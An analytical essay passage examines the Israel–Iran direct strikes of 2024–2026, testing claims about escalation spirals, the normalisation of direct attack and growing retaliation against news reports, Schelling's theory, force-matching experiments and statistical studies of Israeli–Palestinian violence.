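In April the Americans had questioned whether Israel should strike at all, but in October they accepted that it would and argued about the targets. Israel spared nuclear sites and the oil industry, as they wanted, but they also wanted the strike to be more than a gesture. In the White House's *Background Press Call on Israel's Targeted Strikes Against Military Targets in Iran* (2024), held on the night of the attack, an official said the strike was meant to deter future attacks and degrade Iran's ability to carry them out. The American limits applied to what Israel could hit but not how hard, so they were compatible with a strike on 20 military sites.

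The United States also sent Israel a THAAD battery, which intercepts ballistic missiles. Grajewski suggests that this may have encouraged Israel to keep to military targets. It also made a heavy strike less risky for Israel by adding protection against Iranian retaliation. In The National's *Iran in bind after Israel sticks to US-imposed strike limits, say diplomats* (2024), two diplomats in contact with Washington described something close to a bargain. By their account, Biden persuaded Netanyahu that a limited strike would still divide Iran's leaders, and Netanyahu got more help with defence and a free hand against Hamas and Hezbollah. Both diplomats were anonymous and one was plainly pleased with Biden, but the battery and the choice of targets are consistent with their account.

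Outside restraint had also held Iran back, if its officials' account of the summer is true. They had waited for a ceasefire in Gaza, but by late September there was none, and little reason to expect one.

### Israel's second reply

Israel had some reason to worry about looking weak. A source close to Iranian-backed militias told The National that the strike of 19 April had seemed feeble and had not matched Iran's barrage. Chuck Freilich, a former Israeli deputy national security adviser, said that deterring Iran would take a harder blow from the United States than the one Israel had just dealt. Iran then attacked again, and this time its missiles landed in and around Tel Aviv. Netanyahu could hardly have presented another unclaimed three-missile strike as an adequate response.

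Israel's conduct in October suggests that appearances were not its main concern. It claimed the strike at once, but its aircraft targeted radars, missile batteries and fuel mixers, which few people would recognise. According to Al Majalla, Israel also withheld footage of the bombing that would have humiliated the Iranian government, although images of its recent attack on the Yemeni port of Hodeida had circulated widely.

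The military aim explains the choice of targets much better. Destroying missile plants would limit what Iran could fire in a third or fourth barrage, and destroying air defences would make any later Israeli attack easier. Daniel Hagari, the Israeli military's spokesman, said Israel now had "broader aerial freedom of operation in Iran", according to USIP's *Israel Strikes Iran*. Israel would have gained both advantages even if only the two armed forces had known about the strike.

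The military aim alone does not explain why Israel waited, because it would have gained from the same damage in April. By October the risk had fallen. RANE, a risk-intelligence company, cited the war in Gaza and a possible ground war against Hezbollah as reasons for Israel's restraint in April. By late October Israel had killed Hezbollah's leaders, and Grajewski argues that the weakening of Iran's allies had stripped Iran of its outer layers of defence. Israel also had American consent and an American missile-defence battery.

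The wish to look forceful probably explains why Israel had to strike openly and do more than it had in April, but it does not explain why Israel hit so many sites or chose those particular ones. Netanyahu could have met the demand for a visible response with a much smaller operation, but wrecking air defences and missile production across several provinces required a large one.

### The answer that Iran promised

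Iranian officials reserved the right to respond to the 26 October strike, but at first they did not sound eager to do so. Khamenei left the decision to "our officials". A commentator in Iran International's *Khamenei seeks to avoid responsibility for potential war with Israel* saw this as his usual way of avoiding blame for hard decisions.

Iran's threats then grew, which USIP attributes partly to satellite images in the Western press that showed how much Israel had destroyed. On 31 October Ali Fadavi, the deputy commander of the Guards, called a response "definite" and said that Iran had not left an aggression unanswered in 40 years, although it had left one unanswered that April. Khamenei promised "a crushing response" on 2 November. In February 2025, nearly four months later, Iran had still not carried out the planned attack, Operation True Promise 3. Three Guards commanders threatened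 it within a single week that month, according to The Jerusalem Post.

Military weakness is the best-supported reason. Two days after the strike, Grajewski wrote that retaliating with damaged air defences might invite an even more devastating attack on Iran. At about the same time, a Western diplomat told The National that the poor performance of Iran's missiles had undermined the hardliners' case for another round. Behrouz Esbati, a Guards general who had served in Syria, gave a similar warning in January 2025. Iran International's *Loss of Syria and financial stress preclude Iranian strike on Israel* quotes him as saying that if Iran began a new operation, "the enemy will respond with renewed attacks". Iran International is a London-based broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, but it took his words from Tabnak, a conservative Iranian news site.

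Esbati spoke after rebels overthrew Iran's ally Bashar al-Assad in Syria in December. That loss may explain why Iran held back in January, but not why it held back in November. Esbati thought Iran should have struck earlier and said he did not know who had decided against it, so at least one general believed a reply had been possible in the autumn. Esmail Kowsari, a Guards general and member of parliament, blamed a lack of money. This may be true, but it is also easier for a general to admit than military inferiority. Iran's losses in Lebanon are a better explanation than Syria or money, because they came before the Israeli strike.

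Iran had political grounds for not retaliating, at least at first. Israel had spared the oil industry and the nuclear sites, so Iranian officials could plausibly call the attack limited. An Arab diplomat told The National that they were playing down the damage to justify doing nothing. The United States had told Iran through several channels that the exchange should end there. An Iraqi politician close to Iran-backed factions spoke of unspecified "understandings" between the two governments before the American election of 5 November. Retaliation might also have spoiled the chance of ceasefires that Iran's allies in Lebanon and Gaza needed.

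These reasons fit the mild tone of the first few days, but they fit less well after Khamenei promised a response in his speech of 2 November. If politics alone had been holding Iran back, that speech should have led to an attack. The danger of another Israeli strike, against weaker defences, remained and could have outweighed the embarrassment of breaking the promise. In January, Hossein Taeb, an adviser to the Guards' commander, gave a more dignified reason for waiting, saying that Iran should carry out such operations when they were "strategically effective". Iran International's *IRGC official suggests Iran's strikes on Israel lacked strategic impact* (2025) interpreted this as an admission that the first two had not been.

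Israel's October strike, its heaviest attack on Iran that year, drew no direct reply, even though Iranian officials at the highest level had publicly promised one. This is a serious problem for the claim that successive retaliations grow larger. Iran had also let the April exchange end with an Israeli strike. Its leaders could resist whatever pressure they felt to outdo the last blow when the likely consequences were severe enough.

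Iran's lack of a reply could still fit the claim if Iran felt bound to answer with something larger, could not risk it, and therefore did nothing. This is possible, but the claim would then predict that the same pressure enlarges some replies and prevents others. The explanation also fits badly with Pezeshkian's statement on 3 November that a ceasefire could affect the "intensity and type" of Iran's response. He was treating the size of the reply as negotiable, which he could not have done if it had to be larger.

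### A spiral, or an exposed Iran

Some analysts had warned of an escalation like October's. RANE said after the April exchange that both sides might decide they needed more force next time to restore deterrence. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told The National that the next round could be more dangerous because Israel and Iran had started to rewrite the rules. After the second exchange, Al Majalla described the year's events as an "intensifying spiral" that careful American management had so far kept short of war.

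Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy at King's College London, had questioned this view before October. "Escalators can go down, as well as up," he said, and wars rarely move through the steps in order. The heavier strikes of October weaken his argument slightly, but Iran's failure to retaliate for the last of them supports it.

Grajewski argued instead that Iran's attempts to set new equations backfired, because each direct attack failed to deter Israel and the exchanges exposed gaps that Israel was increasingly willing to exploit. On this account, Israel's strikes grew because hitting Iran turned out to be easier and safer than Israel had feared, and pride had little to do with it. She did not rule out a cycle, and thought the testing of red lines might continue and even intensify. The Arab diplomat who spoke to The National called the October strike "only round one" and thought Israel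 might attack more boldly if Donald Trump won the election.

The two accounts differ most on what Iran could gain by not retaliating. In a spiral, each strike answers the one before, so either side can break the sequence by not replying. If Israel attacked because Iran had become vulnerable, restraint would protect Iran much less, since its air defences would be just as weak whether or not it had fired first. The spiral account fits Iran's decision of 1 October fairly well, because Iran was answering a series of blows and trying to do better than in April. Grajewski's account better explains Israel's strike on 26 October and why Iran did not answer it.

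## Has repetition made direct attack between Iran and Israel normal?

Iran and Israel have fought directly five times since April 2024. They had two exchanges that year, a twelve-day war in June 2025, a war of nearly six weeks in early 2026 that the United States fought alongside Israel, and a night of strikes in June 2026. The limit on direct attacks that held before April 2024 has plainly gone. It is harder to say whether crossing it repeatedly caused the later attacks, because a government can attack again for reasons unrelated to habit.

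### Why one crossing weakens a limit

In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argued that a limit restrains two enemies because each expects the other to keep to it. They can settle on the same limit without negotiating if it stands out clearly enough, as a river, a border or a class of weapon does. In one of his examples, two armies can arrive at a rule of no poison gas without talking, but to allow some gas, they would have to agree on how much, where and against whom.

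Crossing a limit once can therefore badly weaken it, even if the attack does little damage. The side that was hit stops expecting restraint, and its opponent knows this. Both may still want to keep the conflict small, but they now have to find a new limit, which may be less obvious than the old one. If Iran and Israel replaced their old rule with one that allowed direct attacks only after a serious provocation, both governments would have to guess what counts as serious.

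This argument predicts that neither side will rely on the old limit again, but it does not predict how often they will attack. The normalisation claim adds that each attack makes the next one easier. Leaders who order an attack and survive the retaliation may learn that the risk was bearable. Pilots and missile crews may gain practice on the real route against the real defences. Allies may be less shocked each time, and the public may start to expect an answer in kind, so that a leader who does not attack has to explain why.

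By the end of 2024 both governments had learned some of this, since each had struck the other twice and survived.

### The Twelve-Day War

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, although Iran had not fired on it since the previous October. The operation, Rising Lion, struck the nuclear sites at Natanz and Isfahan, military bases and residential areas, and killed many of Iran's senior commanders at the start. They included Salami and Bagheri, who had both threatened Israel with direct retaliation in April 2024. Amir Avivi, a retired Israeli general, says in JNS's *Six months on, Israel waiting in the wings* that Israel wiped out Iran's air defences within two days. That is probably an overstatement, since American forces still had many to destroy in 2026, but Israeli aircraft did operate over Tehran.

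Iran fired back with waves of missiles and called the operation True Promise 3, the name of the attack its commanders had been promising since the autumn. On 22 June American aircraft struck three Iranian nuclear sites, and the next day Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. A ceasefire took effect on 24 June.

The ceasefire nearly failed within hours. Israel accused Iran of firing after the deadline and sent aircraft to retaliate. Trump pressed Netanyahu to call off the attack while the aircraft were on their way, and Israel bombed a single radar near Tehran instead. Israel had said nothing after it hit a single radar in April 2024, but this time Netanyahu's office announced the strike, and both governments treated it as compatible with a truce. The comparison probably overstates how far attitudes had moved, because one radar was bound to look trivial after twelve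 days of bombing, but neither government needed to pretend any longer that such a strike had not happened.

Three days after the ceasefire the Israeli defence minister, Israel Katz, said it would last only as long as Iran did not rebuild its missile or nuclear programmes. He described an "enforcement plan" and said Iran was no longer immune. This sounded like moving the campaign between wars from Syria to Iran itself. If Israel had carried out the plan, open air strikes on Iran might have become as routine as those in Syria. But the ceasefire held for eight months, even though Iran's air defences were in ruins and Israel had announced a policy that would have justified attacking.

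### The war of February to April 2026

The quiet ended on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran after talks between Washington and Tehran broke down. The opening strikes killed Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Israel said about 200 of its aircraft took part, in the largest sortie in its history. Iran began firing missiles at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces about two and a half hours after the attack started.

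By the second week of April, neither side's attacks were merely symbolic. Iran had launched roughly 2,181 ballistic missiles and 5,156 drones, according to *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues, 2026), an update from JINSA, a Washington institute that favours close military ties between the United States and Israel. The update also quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that American forces had struck 13,000 targets and destroyed about 80 percent of Iran's air defence systems.

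The ceasefire of 8 April, like the one before it, did not stop the attacks immediately. Iran fired 155 missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states that day, and Israel struck Iran again before stopping. Cicurel and colleagues suspect that Tehran could not halt all its crews at once and saw some advantage in letting them continue just before negotiations.

A more lasting problem was that the parties disagreed about whether the truce covered Lebanon. Pakistan, which had mediated, said it did, but Israel said it did not and opened an expanded operation against Hezbollah the same day. US Vice President JD Vance called the disagreement "a legitimate misunderstanding", while Iranian President Pezeshkian warned that Iran would never abandon the Lebanese. Iran nevertheless held its fire against Israel for two months while Israeli forces fought in Lebanon.

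### The exchange of June 2026

On Sunday 7 June Israel bombed Beirut's southern suburbs, Hezbollah's main base of support, and said it was responding to Hezbollah fire on northern Israel. Lebanese state media reported two people killed and 11 wounded. The United States had asked Israel to stand down days earlier, according to AP. Iran had warned that it would retaliate, and that night it launched 11 missiles at Israel, according to the Israeli news site Ynet.

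Trump then called Netanyahu. A senior American official told AP that Trump had urged him not to retaliate immediately and thought he had succeeded. "I call the shots," Trump told the *Financial Times*. Israel attacked anyway early on Monday, striking air defences in western and central Iran, and people reported explosions in Tehran, Isfahan and Tabriz. Iran fired several more waves of missiles in response, and Israel bombed a petrochemical complex at Mahshahr in the south-west. The Houthis joined in from Yemen.

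Utah Public Radio's *After trading missile fire, Israel and Iran pull back — for now* (2026) reports that Iran fired nearly 30 ballistic missiles in all, according to the Israeli military, and that dozens of Israeli warplanes took part. It mentions brush fires in Israel but no damage or injuries, while Ynet reports a damaged hangar at the Ramat David air base. Early accounts reported no deaths on either side, but later ones said Israel had killed two Iranian soldiers.

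Both sides stopped firing on Monday 8 June. Trump publicly told them to stop shooting, Iran's military announced a halt, and Netanyahu said that Israel's fire was "on hold". Al-Monitor's *Live Updates* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Netanyahu agreed to this after a phone call with Trump. Later that week Iran and the United States exchanged further strikes, but Israel was not involved.

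Netanyahu's defiance of Trump may have been smaller than it looked. The official spoke only of holding off "for the time being", and the White House would not say whether Israel had coordinated the strikes with it. Iran's foreign ministry insisted that Israel must have. But Trump had publicly said he wanted no reply, and Israel replied within hours. It had also replied in April 2024 after Biden advised against it, and in June 2025 while Trump was trying to turn its aircraft back. Each time, American pressure seems to have made Israel's reply smaller or shorter without preventing it.

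### The argument over the "equation"

Netanyahu said afterwards that Iran and Hezbollah had tried to impose "a new equation", which he called "intolerable and unacceptable", according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Under that equation, Iran would fire on Israel from Iranian territory if Israel attacked Hezbollah in Lebanon. Katz's own rule was that Israel would bomb Beirut's southern suburbs each time Hezbollah attacked northern Israel, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran, Israel say hostilities on hold after first attacks since truce* (2026).

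Neither man argued that direct attack was off limits. Netanyahu rejected Iran's rule by boasting that he had ordered strikes on military and economic targets throughout Iran. In early 2024 the two governments disagreed about whether open attacks were permissible at all, but by June 2026 they disagreed about which provocations justified them. This is strong evidence that the old limit no longer holds, and the two governments appear to be searching for a new one, as Schelling's argument would suggest.

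Iran said it would attack again, more severely, if Israel persisted in Lebanon. Israel bombed southern Lebanon on the day of the halt and struck Beirut's southern suburbs again later in June, but Iran does not appear to have fired on Israel in response. Iran's rule therefore seems to have held no better than Salami's equation of 2024.

### How long the quiet lasted

If each attack made the next one easier, the gaps between exchanges should generally have shortened. The table shows the number of days from the last direct strike of one exchange to the first direct strike of the next. It excludes fighting in third countries and strikes that involved only Iran and the United States.

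| Exchange | Who struck directly first | First direct strike | Last direct strike | Days of quiet afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Iran | 13 April 2024 | 19 April 2024 | 165 |
| October 2024 | Iran | 1 October 2024 | 26 October 2024 | 230 |
| Twelve-Day War | Israel | 13 June 2025 | 24 June 2025 | 249 |
| War of 2026 | Israel and the United States | 28 February 2026 | 8 April 2026 | 60 |
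| June 2026 | Iran | 7 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | About 150 by early November, apparently unbroken |

The periods of quiet between rounds of direct attack grew longer twice before one was shorter, which simple erosion would not predict. The short one is also the least comparable to the others, because in April 2026 the parties had suspended a war rather than ended it, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Israel was still fighting Iran's main ally. Fighting can resume quickly under such conditions whether or not anyone has grown used to it.

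Direct attacks also remained rare. Even if both wars brought strikes every day, Iran and Israel attacked each other on only about 59 of the 787 days from 13 April 2024 to 8 June 2026 (7 to 8 percent), and 52 of those 59 days fell within the two wars.

The intervals between direct attacks are a crude measure, though, because they don't account for provocations in between. A government that waits eight months when nothing provokes it has shown less restraint than one that absorbs a serious attack every week without retaliating. The intervals also depend on how long it takes to build missiles, repair bases or plan a campaign. The time a government takes to respond to a particular provocation is a better measure.

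Iran has become quicker to retaliate. It waited 12 days after the Damascus strike in April 2024, four days after Israel killed Nasrallah that September, and less than a day after the bombing of Beirut in June 2026. Israel took five days to reply in April 2024, 25 days in October and a matter of hours in June 2026. Israel's delays did not shrink steadily, but both countries responded by far the fastest in June 2026. Readiness explains some of this, since both armed forces had been at war two months earlier and had targets, crews and warning systems prepared. Such practice is one way repetition is supposed to make attack easier, so it partly supports the claim that direct attack has become normal.

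Iran also responded to a smaller provocation than before. In 2024 it fired after Israel had killed Iranian generals and the leaders of Iran's closest allies. In June 2026 it fired after a raid in Lebanon that reportedly killed two people, neither known to be Iranian. Iran had a particular reason to react in 2026, because it regarded the April truce as covering Lebanon and may have feared that silence would concede that it did not. But after Iran's October 2024 barrage, Israel bombed the same suburbs for weeks and Iran did not fire again.

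However, the gaps between the exchanges Iran began suggest that direct attack has not become normal. Iran has begun a direct exchange three times when it was not already under attack on its own soil. The first two were 171 days apart, and the third came 614 days after the second. Iran fought two wars during those 614 days, so it had both practice and grievances. If firing on Israel had become an ordinary tool of Iranian policy, Iran's leaders would probably have used it more often.

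### What allies and the public came to expect

The signs that the public has grown used to such attacks are mixed. Hürriyet Daily News reports that café terraces in Tehran were full on 8 June, but traffic was lighter and more people were queuing for petrol than usual. In Tel Aviv people went to shelters. The main oil prices rose by more than 5 percent on fears of renewed war, then fell back most of the way the same day. Israel reopened most of its schools and Iran lifted its restrictions on civilian flights soon after the strikes paused, according to Africanews' *Iran and Israel pause strikes after rapid escalation of hostilities* (2026). People who have lived through two wars may recover quickly from a night of missiles because they find it normal, or because it was much milder than they had feared.

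Repeated opinion surveys would be far better evidence than evidence from cafés if they asked Israelis and Iranians the same questions after each exchange: whether they had expected an attack, whether they thought another was likely within the year, and whether they would want their government to answer it directly. Researchers would need to read the Iranian surveys cautiously, because people may not speak freely about a war to a stranger. Support for an attack would not be enough to show that people see it as normal, since they can back an attack they still regard as extraordinary.

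The expectation of a reply was clearer among Israeli politicians. Netanyahu was under pressure from both his allies and the opposition to answer the June barrage, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Week's *Has the Iran war entered a dangerous new phase?*. The article also quotes Alex Winston of The Jerusalem Post, who argued that without a reply Iran could have fired at Israel whenever it objected to events in Lebanon, and counted on Washington to hold Israel back. For these politicians and Winston, a decision not to attack Iran would have needed justification.

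US acceptance of direct attacks has varied rather than grown steadily. In April 2024 the United States helped shoot down Iran's missiles and advised Israel not to retaliate. It bombed Iran in June 2025 and opened a war jointly with Israel in February 2026, but by that June it was trying to stop Israel from firing at all. AP reports that Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Pakistan and Qatar also urged Washington to restrain Israel and pressed Iran to stop. Their officials were mainly worried about the peace talks. Outside governments still did not regard these attacks as normal, but they seem to have objected more to the timing and the danger than to the breach of an old rule.

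### The limits, one by one

Iran openly broke the limit on attacking the other state from its own territory on 13 April 2024. Israel broke it on 19 April without acknowledging the attack, then openly on 26 October. Neither state has gone back to relying on that limit, even during long periods of quiet.

Open attacks on Iran's nuclear sites took longer to begin. After years of secret sabotage, Israel first openly bombed working nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States did so on 22 June. Israel had once expected Iran to retaliate directly only for such an attack, but Iran had already fired on Israel twice over lesser matters.

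Israel's attacks on Iranian energy sites are the best single example of erosion in the record. Israel spared these sites in October 2024, in its heaviest strike on Iran that year. On 14 June 2025 it hit a gas facility at South Pars, the field that Iran shares with Qatar, and within days Iranian missiles had damaged the oil refinery at Haifa. On 18 March 2026 Israel attacked South Pars again, affecting about 12 percent of Iran's gas production, and Iran struck energy sites in Israel and the Gulf. In June 2026 Israel bombed the petrochemical complex at Mahshahr during an exchange that lasted one night, so a kind of target it had spared in 2024 had become part of a limited reply. The parallel is not exact, because a petrochemical plant matters less to Iran's income than oil exports do.

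Attacks on leaders came last. Israel killed Haniyeh, a foreign guest, in Tehran in July 2024, and Iran's top commanders on 13 June 2025. That month Trump wrote that the United States would not kill Khamenei, at least for the time being. Israel and the United States killed him on 28 February 2026.

Repeated crossings wore down only the limit on attacking territory. Most of the other limits then fell together rather than gradually, as the word "erosion" would suggest. Those on attacking nuclear sites, energy and senior commanders all fell within about two days in June 2025, because Israel had decided on a war that required it to ignore them.

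### Wars planned for other reasons

The rival explanation is that Israel decided to attack because it could finally do so at an acceptable risk. Israel had wanted to destroy Iran's nuclear programme long before 2024, and its objection to an Iranian bomb did not depend on how often the two states had exchanged missiles. By mid-2025 the obstacles had shrunk, since Hezbollah and Iran's air defences were both much weaker and Trump had replaced Biden.

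Israeli and American descriptions of the wars mostly fit this account. Yossi Kuperwasser, a retired general who heads a research institute in Jerusalem, told JNS that the war of 2026 was "an opportunity" to do significant damage to Iran's nuclear infrastructure and missile production. Caine listed the American objectives as Iran's missiles and drones, its navy and its defence industry, according to Cicurel and colleagues. Netanyahu spoke of helping Iranians to cast off their government. None of these aims involved responding to a recent Iranian attack, and no such attack had preceded either war.

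The quiet between June 2025 and February 2026 may have been preparation for war rather than a sign that the limit on direct attack was regaining force. Eight months is a plausible time to replenish weapons, choose targets and win over an ally, and a state planning a war has good reason to stay quiet beforehand. Preparation would also explain why Katz's enforcement plan did not produce a stream of small strikes.

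Israel's conduct since June 2026 suggests that opportunity, rather than any shared limit, decides when it attacks. Avivi told JNS that Israel was waiting for the right moment and had one to two years while Trump remained in office. In early November, Netanyahu was reportedly pressing Trump for a broader campaign after the American midterm elections, according to Ben Ari (2026) in *US launches 'defensive' strike on Iran after aircraft comes under fire*. International Business Times' *Netanyahu Sought to Conduct an Operation in Iran Before Israel's Elections* (2026) relays a claim by Israel's Channel 12 that Netanyahu had sought an operation in Iran before Israel's own elections, and that the United States found out through an Israeli operative's mistake and stopped it. This is a single second-hand report of a secret plan and deserves caution, but if it is true, only US intervention prevented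 another Israeli attack.

The rival account explains Israel's wars much better than Iran's behaviour. Iran had no opening to exploit in June 2026. It had lost its supreme leader and, by the American count, most of its air defences, yet it attacked a stronger enemy over a raid in another country. Fear of losing its say over Lebanon explains that decision better than opportunity does. The account's other weakness is that Iran decided within hours, which it had not done in 2024. A lower threshold would explain that speed.

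The other weakness is that the earlier exchanges helped create the opportunity. Israel destroyed important air-defence batteries in October 2024 while answering an Iranian barrage, and Biden is unlikely to have agreed to the strike without that barrage. Avivi adds that when the Americans saw what Israel achieved in June 2025, they understood that a war against Iran "can be done". He offers this as an account of military success, but it also fits the normalisation claim that leaders learn from one attack that the next is feasible.

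Repetition may have led to war by changing what leaders thought acceptable, or by destroying the radars and commanders that had made attack dangerous. Only the first is threshold erosion. The evidence for physical damage is stronger, because satellite images and battle results show it, whereas the change in leaders' minds has to be inferred from what they did. The opportunity created by that damage better explains the two wars. Normalisation better explains June 2026, though the evidence for it comes from a single night in the middle of an unfinished war.

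### How to tell habit from opportunity

Israeli cabinet records would be the best evidence of whether repetition lowered the barrier to direct attack. If ministers approved the June 2025 attack because Iran's 2024 barrages had killed so few people, then repetition had lowered the barrier by teaching them that direct war was survivable. If they mainly discussed the state of Iran's radars and centrifuges, repetition had not lowered it, or at least not in that way. Even these records could mislead, because ministers rarely discuss assumptions they all share.

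Until historians can read those records, the most useful cases are attacks that had little military reason. If opportunity explains the attacks, there should be a few large operations when the enemy is weak. If direct attack has become normal, there should also be smaller ones over minor provocations, at times when neither side stands to gain much. So far there have been two long-planned wars and one small exchange, and many occasions when Israel or Iran could have fired and did not.

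Iran's recovery could provide a cleaner test. Israel spent part of the June 2026 exchange bombing air defences that Iran was restoring, and in November American forces destroyed what Trump called "a little bit of an anti-aircraft device". Iran is also said to be negotiating with Russia for the S-400, which is more advanced than the S-300s it lost, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump says US launched 'minor' strikes on Iran*. If Iran gets such defences working and Israel then stops attacking, Israel's earlier attacks probably depended on Iran's weakness. If Israel continues to strike over events like those of June 2026, at greater risk to its pilots and with less to gain, the case that direct attack has become normal will be much stronger.

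## Must each reply exceed the last one to look forceful?

Stating the growth claim as a rule makes it easier to see what would count for or against it.

### The rule in numbers

In a simple version of the claim, each reply equals k times the blow as felt, which is the size of the attack in the eyes of the side that suffered it. The claim that replies grow requires k to be above 1. If k is exactly 1, the two sides match each other indefinitely, and if it is below 1, the exchange dies away.

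Suppose an exchange opens with an attack of size 100, and both sides follow the rule for five further moves. With k = 1.2, the moves are 120, 144, 173, 207 and about 249. With k = 0.8, they are 80, 64, 51, 41 and about 33. Adding a fifth each time, which few people would notice in a single reply, makes the last attack about two and a half times as large as the first. These values of k are illustrative, and nobody has measured k for a government.

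An exchange can shrink even when one side always hits back harder, because the two sides can have different multipliers. Suppose a strong state always answers with 1.5 times the blow it felt, while its weaker opponent manages only half. If the strong state opens with 100, the next moves are 50, 75, 38 and 56. Each of the strong state's replies is larger than the blow it answers, but the exchange still shrinks because the product of the two multipliers, 1.5 × 0.5, is less than 1.

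The two sides rarely agree on how bad a strike was. A government sees its own dead and damaged buildings, but has to estimate the enemy's losses from satellite images. If each side feels every strike as a fifth heavier than the attacker believed it to be, the strikes will grow by a fifth with each reply even if both sides aim for exact parity. Growth alone is therefore poor evidence that either side wanted to outdo the other.

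The same words also make the rule hard to refute, since its defenders can always claim that a small reply felt large. A fair test requires choosing a measure beforehand, such as deaths, sites hit or weapons fired, and keeping to it.

Better interception can also force a state to fire many more missiles to exceed its last reply. Suppose, for illustration, that it fires 100 missiles and 10 land. To have 1.2 times the visible effect next time, it needs 12 to land. If the defenders improve and only 5 percent get through, it has to fire 240, or 2.4 times as many as before. But if a larger share gets through, a state can fire fewer weapons and land more of them, as Iran did in October 2024 compared with April.

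Iran's odds worsened in this way during the war of early 2026. ACLED, which collects data on political violence, reports in its *Middle East Overview* (2026) that defenders intercepted 46 percent of Iranian strikes on the Gulf states in the first week and over 70 percent in the fifth, so the share getting through fell from 54 percent to less than 30 percent. Iran would have needed at least 1.8 times as many weapons to keep the same effect, and about 2.2 times as many to increase it by a fifth. Instead, its average number of daily attacks fell sharply.

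That is weak evidence against the rule, because Iran was under heavy bombardment and may have been unable to fire more. ACLED also attributes part of the higher interception rate to the fall in attacks and to more predictable targets.

### An experiment with fingers

In the best-known laboratory study of escalating retaliation, *Two Eyes for an Eye* (*Science*, 2003), Shergill, Bays and colleagues tested six pairs of volunteers. Each volunteer rested a left index finger in a mould under a small lever. A motor first pressed one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds at a time. The researchers told both to apply the same force they had just felt, but neither knew what instructions the other had received.

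The force grew in every pair, by an average of 38 percent per turn over eight turns. Compounded, that makes the last push about 13 times as strong as the first. The same growth rate would turn the attack of 100 in the illustration above into one of 500 within five moves. Yet the volunteers were told to keep k at 1 and had nothing to gain by looking tough.

A second experiment, with 12 other people, suggested why. A motor pressed on each person's left finger, and the person tried to reproduce the force. People consistently pushed too hard when they pressed with their other hand, but came much closer when they used a joystick to control the motor. Shergill and colleagues concluded that the brain predicts the sensations a person's own movement will cause and partly cancels them, so a push feels about half as strong to the person making it as to the person receiving it.

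In later experiments, the escalation had a limit. Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016), in *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, first had eight people reproduce a robot's push with the same finger that had felt it. They pushed too hard when the robot's force was below 2 newtons and too softly when it was above. The researchers then had 16 pairs exchange forces from opposite sides of a curtain, starting anywhere from 2 to 10 newtons. The pairs settled near the force that individuals had reproduced accurately, so exchanges that began with strong pushes grew weaker.

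Another 15 pairs sat face to face, and most de-escalated much further. In 11 pairs, both people pushed back far more weakly than they had been pushed, and the force quickly decayed. In the other four, neither person did this. Takagi and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was eye contact, closeness or something the partners read in each other's reactions.

Their results suggest a different rule, in which k falls as the blows get heavier. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each reply is 40 plus 0.8 times the last blow. Starting from 100, the next five moves are 120, 136, 149, 159 and 167, and the sequence levels off at 200. An exchange that opened above 200 would shrink towards it. The first reply is 120, just as it was with k fixed at 1.2, so after one or two moves nobody could tell whether an exchange will keep growing or is about to level off. Most exchanges between states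 have only a few moves.

Neither experiment reveals much about governments. The cancelling of self-made sensations depends on nerves and muscles, so there is no reason to expect a figure near 38 percent in air strikes. States also act through instruments and at a distance, which is closer to the joystick, where people were fairly accurate, and they can take days to compare reports before they answer. But Shergill and colleagues do establish that two parties can escalate while both sincerely try to match each other. Researchers who see a growing exchange between states therefore need further evidence before they attribute it to pride.

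### Who retaliates in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict

Statistical studies of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict use data on real violence, and they disagree about whether both sides retaliate at all. In *The Cycle of Violence?*, Jaeger and Paserman (2008) used daily counts of people killed on each side from September 2000 to January 2005, during the Second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising. For each side they estimated a reaction function, an equation that predicts how many people that side kills on a given day from the deaths on both sides over the preceding days.

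Israeli deaths helped predict later Palestinian deaths, but not the reverse. Economists call this predictive link Granger causality, though one event can reliably precede another without causing it. In a 2005 draft of the paper, Jaeger and Paserman concluded that Israel reacted predictably to Palestinian violence, while Palestinian attacks had no measurable relation to Israel's recent actions. They rejected the popular view of the violence as tit-for-tat. They also found little sign that either side's violence directly deterred the other or left it unable to respond.

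Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher (2010), in *Both sides retaliate in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, came to the opposite conclusion, that Palestinians did retaliate, by counting more kinds of violence over a longer period. They added the Qassam rockets that Palestinian groups fired from Gaza, most of which killed nobody and so were missing from counts of deaths. Their data ran from 2000 to 2008 and covered 4,874 Palestinian and 1,062 Israeli deaths, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. After Israel killed Palestinians, the probability that Palestinians would kill Israelis rose, although the number they killed did not.

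That last detail matters for the growth claim because if attacks become more likely but no deadlier, retaliation is not growing. This pattern is closer to what the normalisation claim describes, though the study was not designed to test either claim.

A third group, Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock, argued in *The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada* that even the original data show both sides retaliating. They objected to Jaeger and Paserman's choice to look back 14 days for both sides, because Israel could strike quickly, whereas Palestinian groups had to get past checkpoints and often failed. Standard tests supported eight days, and with that change Palestinian reactions became visible, although the p-value of 0.072 just misses the usual 5 percent cutoff. The group also argued that the statistical model was wrong for data in which most days have no deaths, and found retaliation on both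 sides with models designed for such data.

Their kill-ratio is the number of people one side eventually kills for each death it suffers, if the other side does not hit back again. With Jaeger and Paserman's own model, the ratio is 1.32 for Israel and 0.094 for the Palestinians. These are the nearest thing in the literature to a measured k for each side. Their product is 0.12, so an Israeli death would lead, through Israel's reply and the Palestinian answer to it, to about an eighth of another Israeli death. On these figures, retaliation died out instead of growing, even though Israel killed more than one person for each one it lost.

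This multiplication is not in the paper, and it leaves out a great deal. The ratios cover more than four years, so they average out surges like the one in March 2002, when Palestinian attacks killed over 100 Israelis and Israeli incursions killed nearly 250 Palestinians in a single month. They also don't show what either side wanted, since the low Palestinian ratio reflects Israeli checkpoints and failed bombings as well as any restraint.

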